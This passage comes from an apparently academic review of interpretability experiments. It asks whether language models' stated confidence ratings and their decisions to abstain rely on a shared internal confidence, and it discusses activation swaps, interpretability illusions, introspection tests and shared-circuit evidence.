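The model might instead store the threshold at a position after the question, where the activations may also contain the donor run's decision. In that case, the experimenter should choose a donor question on which the model's confidence is 90. The model answers the donor question at a threshold of 80 and the recipient question at a threshold of 60, but the swap should make it abstain on the recipient question. As in the price example, copying the donor's output could not produce that abstention.

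Reversing the rule tests whether a high number simply makes the model cautious. The new prompt tells the model to give only answers it is less than 60% sure of, because someone will check them. If its confidence is 70%, the model should withhold its answer. If the experimenter then swaps in a threshold of 80%, the model should give the answer. If 80 instead works as a cue for caution, the model should become more likely to abstain under both rules.

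A final version adds an irrelevant number, such as the number of questions in the quiz. Swapping the internal record of that number from 60 to 80 should make no difference.

The table lists the predictions of four accounts for a model that starts with a confidence of 70 and a threshold of 60, unless the row gives other values. The intervention in the last row uses activations from a different answer to the same question to change the confidence behind the rating, rather than the threshold.

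| Change | One shared confidence | Separate confidences for report and decision | High numbers prompt caution | Question features decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold from 60 to 80 | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains more often | No change |
| The same, with confidence at 90 | Still answers | Still answers | Abstains more often | No change |
| Threshold from 60 to 80, reversed rule | Starts to answer | Starts to answer | Abstains more often | No change |
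| Irrelevant number from 60 to 80 | Still answers | Still answers | May abstain more often | No change |
| Confidence behind the rating from 70 to 50 | Abstains | Still answers | Still answers | Still answers |

The threshold swaps test whether the model compares its confidence with the threshold, but they do not show whether its stated confidence comes from the same internal confidence. Only the last row distinguishes one shared internal confidence from two separate ones, so the experiment needs both kinds of swap.

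Real decisions would be less clear-cut. A policy temperature of 18 points fits Gemma 3's abstention when no threshold is stated. At that temperature, the same swap would raise the chance of abstaining from about 36% to 64%, so the experimenter would need many questions.

The model must also follow thresholds, which rules out Moon's small models and the untrained Qwen3-14B. The 4-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues trained would be suitable, because its abstention rises with the threshold. However, the training might have created the comparison, so a positive result would not show that models without that training make it. None of the experiments described so far swapped a threshold inside a model.

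### Why agreement between tests can mislead

Passing several tests is weaker evidence for an account if the tests share a flaw. Suppose a false account has a 20% chance of passing each of three tests. Its chance of passing all three is 0.8% if the tests are independent, but still 20% if one confound decides all three outcomes.

Several of the experiments on Gemma 3's ratings share a possible confound of this kind. The steering vectors, the swaps and the probes all relied on the model's own ratings to identify high and low confidence. If familiar-looking answers get higher ratings, all three methods could pick up familiarity. New sets of questions help only if they include answers for which familiarity and confidence differ. Kumaran and colleagues found the same role for the post-answer position on BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, and on MMLU, but familiar answers might get higher ratings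 there too.

An intervention can also work through a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when an experimenter patches only a single direction in the activations.

For example, suppose one activation is 1 on confident questions and −1 on unconfident ones, but no later part of the network uses it. A second activation affects the output but is always 0 without patching. The experimenter patches along the diagonal between them, replacing a confident question's value in that direction with an unconfident question's. This changes the pair of activations from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The output changes because the second activation is now −1, even though that activation carries no information about confidence when the model runs normally.

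Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real model, inside an *MLP layer*, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token position separately. The direction seemed to hold information about where names appeared in a sentence, even though earlier work had found that the layer contributed very little to the task. They argue that patches in the residual stream are less prone to the problem.

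The swaps in Gemma 3 replaced the whole residual-stream vector at one position, so this problem does not apply to them directly. It is also less likely with vectors built from the average difference between two groups, because a direction that never varies adds nothing to that difference. But a search that trains directions to produce the desired output can run into it, and locating a threshold would probably require that kind of search.

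The Alpaca researchers dispute the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They show that the proposed test for illusions can reject a direction that everyone agrees is real. The test removes the part of the direction that doesn't change the output of later weights and measures how much of the effect remains. In a three-unit example from the original paper, only 20% of the correct direction's effect remained.

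Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from the real model. They think the search failed to find any relevant structure, because accuracy after swaps in the MLP layers was at most 4.2%, although the model did the task correctly 91.6% of the time. This is a good reason to require high accuracy before claiming to have located a variable. But high accuracy would not remove the concern about unused routes, because a swap can change the output in the predicted way even if the model normally computes it differently.

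High accuracy may also fail to single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was on. Both algorithms they tested matched this network perfectly under swaps, each in several places.

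A model might compare C with T directly, or subtract T from its evidence and check whether the result is positive. It would matter little if the tests could not separate these algorithms, because both use a graded confidence. It would matter much more if an algorithm that doesn't use confidence passed the same tests, so researchers should test the caution-cue and question-feature accounts as well as checking that the comparison account fits.

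The evidence also depends on how researchers read the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if the reading can be arbitrarily complex. They reached 100% accuracy after swapping activations in language models with random weights. These models cannot do the task, so the match came from the complex reading rather than the network.

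Restricting the search to linear directions avoids this result, but it could miss confidence that the model stores in a more complicated form. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance the two risks. Researchers can choose a reading using one set of prompts, then test it unchanged on new questions, wordings and thresholds, as the Alpaca researchers did. They can also report how complex the reading had to be. A perfect match needed a more complex reading in the random models than later in training.

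### When a self-report is grounded

A stated confidence could depend on C and still be a poor report of it. To be *grounded* in an internal state, a report should describe that state accurately and change when the state changes. The state should also influence the report directly, not only through text the model has already written, such as doubts in its reasoning.

A stricter standard also requires the model to represent the state as a fact about itself. Otherwise, an intervention might make the words "Almost certain" more likely without changing the model's representation of its own confidence in the answer.

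*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes experiments on whether models can report a state that experimenters have put in them. The experimenters told a model that they might inject "thoughts" into its activations. They then added a vector for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked whether the model noticed anything. On control trials, they added no vector.

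Some models could sometimes detect that a concept had been injected and name it. In one example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought before it had written anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. But it also described the thought as "overly intense". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* warns that such details may not come from the internal state, so one reply can contain both a grounded report and invented detail.

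A model may also report an injection simply because steering has made it readier to agree, as *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* found. Control trials, which contain no injection, help to detect this. The prompt in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells the model that half the trials are controls, and the scoring separates noticing an injection from naming the right concept. A model that reports an injection on 60% of trials, whether or not there was one, isn't detecting injections. Naming the right concept is better evidence, because being readier to agree doesn't tell the model which concept was injected.

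Concept injection tests whether a model can detect that someone has tampered with it. That ability is different from reporting confidence, and probably harder. If an experimenter lowers C, a grounded rating should fall even if the model does not detect the tampering. A model could therefore fail the concept injection test and still report its confidence accurately.

Gemma 3's ratings meet part of the standard, because swapping activations changed them while the visible text stayed the same. We cannot yet tell whether the ratings describe C accurately, which would require measuring C without using them. The graded swaps described earlier would help by showing whether the same change in C has matching effects on the rating and the decision.

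### Evidence from shared circuits and transfer

If confidence comes from the same processing as the answer, damage to one should damage the other. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SCIURus* with eight Llama and Gemma models of 2 to 13 billion parameters. They trained a probe on the last layer's activations at the end of the question to predict how many of 32 sampled answers would be right, and used the probe's output as the model's confidence.

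They then removed the information about a question's subject and restored the original activations one place at a time. If the same parts of the model produce the answer and the confidence, each restoration should recover about the same share of what each lost. Suppose the removal lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0 and the probe's output from 0.9 to 0.3. A restoration that brings the probability back to 0.4 recovers half the loss, so it should bring the probe's output back to about 0.6.

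This rule predicted the effects well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.6 in most cases. The researchers also disabled whole components one at a time and tested the models on five sets of questions. The change in the probe's output predicted the change in accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set, although the median R² was only 0.33.

A second version disabled random groups of components and used regression to estimate each component's effect. This helps when a model can compensate for the loss of any single component. The estimated effects on accuracy and on the probe were again correlated in all but one case. Teplica and colleagues conclude that the models produce answers and uncertainty largely in the same parts of the network.

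This is useful evidence about where information about correctness comes from, but the design makes a match likely. The researchers trained the probe to predict accuracy from the activations that produce the model's first answer token, so anything that stops the answer from reaching those activations will probably change the probe's output as well. Two different variables can also depend on the same components.

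The probe's confidence and the probability of the right answer did not always rise together. When the question was who owns Google Street View, restoring the word "Google" raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the right answer, "Google". The researchers often saw this pattern when the answer appeared in the question. Information about the answer and information about uncertainty also often reached the end of the question through different layers.

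Teplica and colleagues did not test stated confidence or abstention, and their probe should not be treated as a measure of either. In Gemma 3 27B, interventions just before the answer did not significantly change the stated rating, while interventions after the answer did. The two findings are compatible if the processing that produces an answer also produces information about its reliability, and the model evaluates the answer again after completing it. An experimenter could test this by repeating the restorations and measuring their effects on the stated rating and the decision to abstain or answer, instead of on the probe.

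Testing a probe across languages helps show whether it relies on the wording of the questions. A linear probe trained to predict correctness in one language also works in other languages without further training, and the information it uses is concentrated in the middle layers. The probe therefore cannot be relying only on the first language's vocabulary, though its performance depends on how similar the languages are. It may still be using the topic, such as whether a question is about an obscure footballer, because translation leaves the topic unchanged. These results are for correctness, and a probe for stated confidence or abstention might not transfer in the same way.

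### Which tests have models passed?

"Not tried" in the table means none of the studies described so far ran the test. Most of the positive results concern one output at a time.

| Test | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A probe for correctness works in other languages | Partly passed | Performance depends on how similar the languages are |
| A probe trained on ratings predicts decisions under new wording | Not tried | Existing decision probes learned from decisions |
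| A vector built from ratings changes decisions | Partly passed | Clear in one direction, in Gemma 4 only (*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*) |
| A vector built from decisions changes ratings | Not tried | – |
| A swap moves both outputs towards the donor's value | Partly passed | Kumaran and colleagues showed this for ratings only |
| Ablating one state impairs both outputs | Partly passed | It partly disrupted ratings in Gemma 3, without a test of decisions |
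| Confidence vectors have little effect on unrelated refusals, and random vectors have little effect on either output | Not tried | Itai and colleagues ran similar controls on other abstention vectors, which also affected unrelated refusals |
| A systematic search finds no serious dissociation between report and decision | Not tried | Teplica and colleagues found some mismatches between a probe and accuracy |
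| Swapping only the threshold changes the decision and not the report | Not tried | Wu and colleagues located the results of similar comparisons in Alpaca |
| The report is grounded in the internal confidence | Partly passed | Ratings followed internal changes while the text stayed the same |
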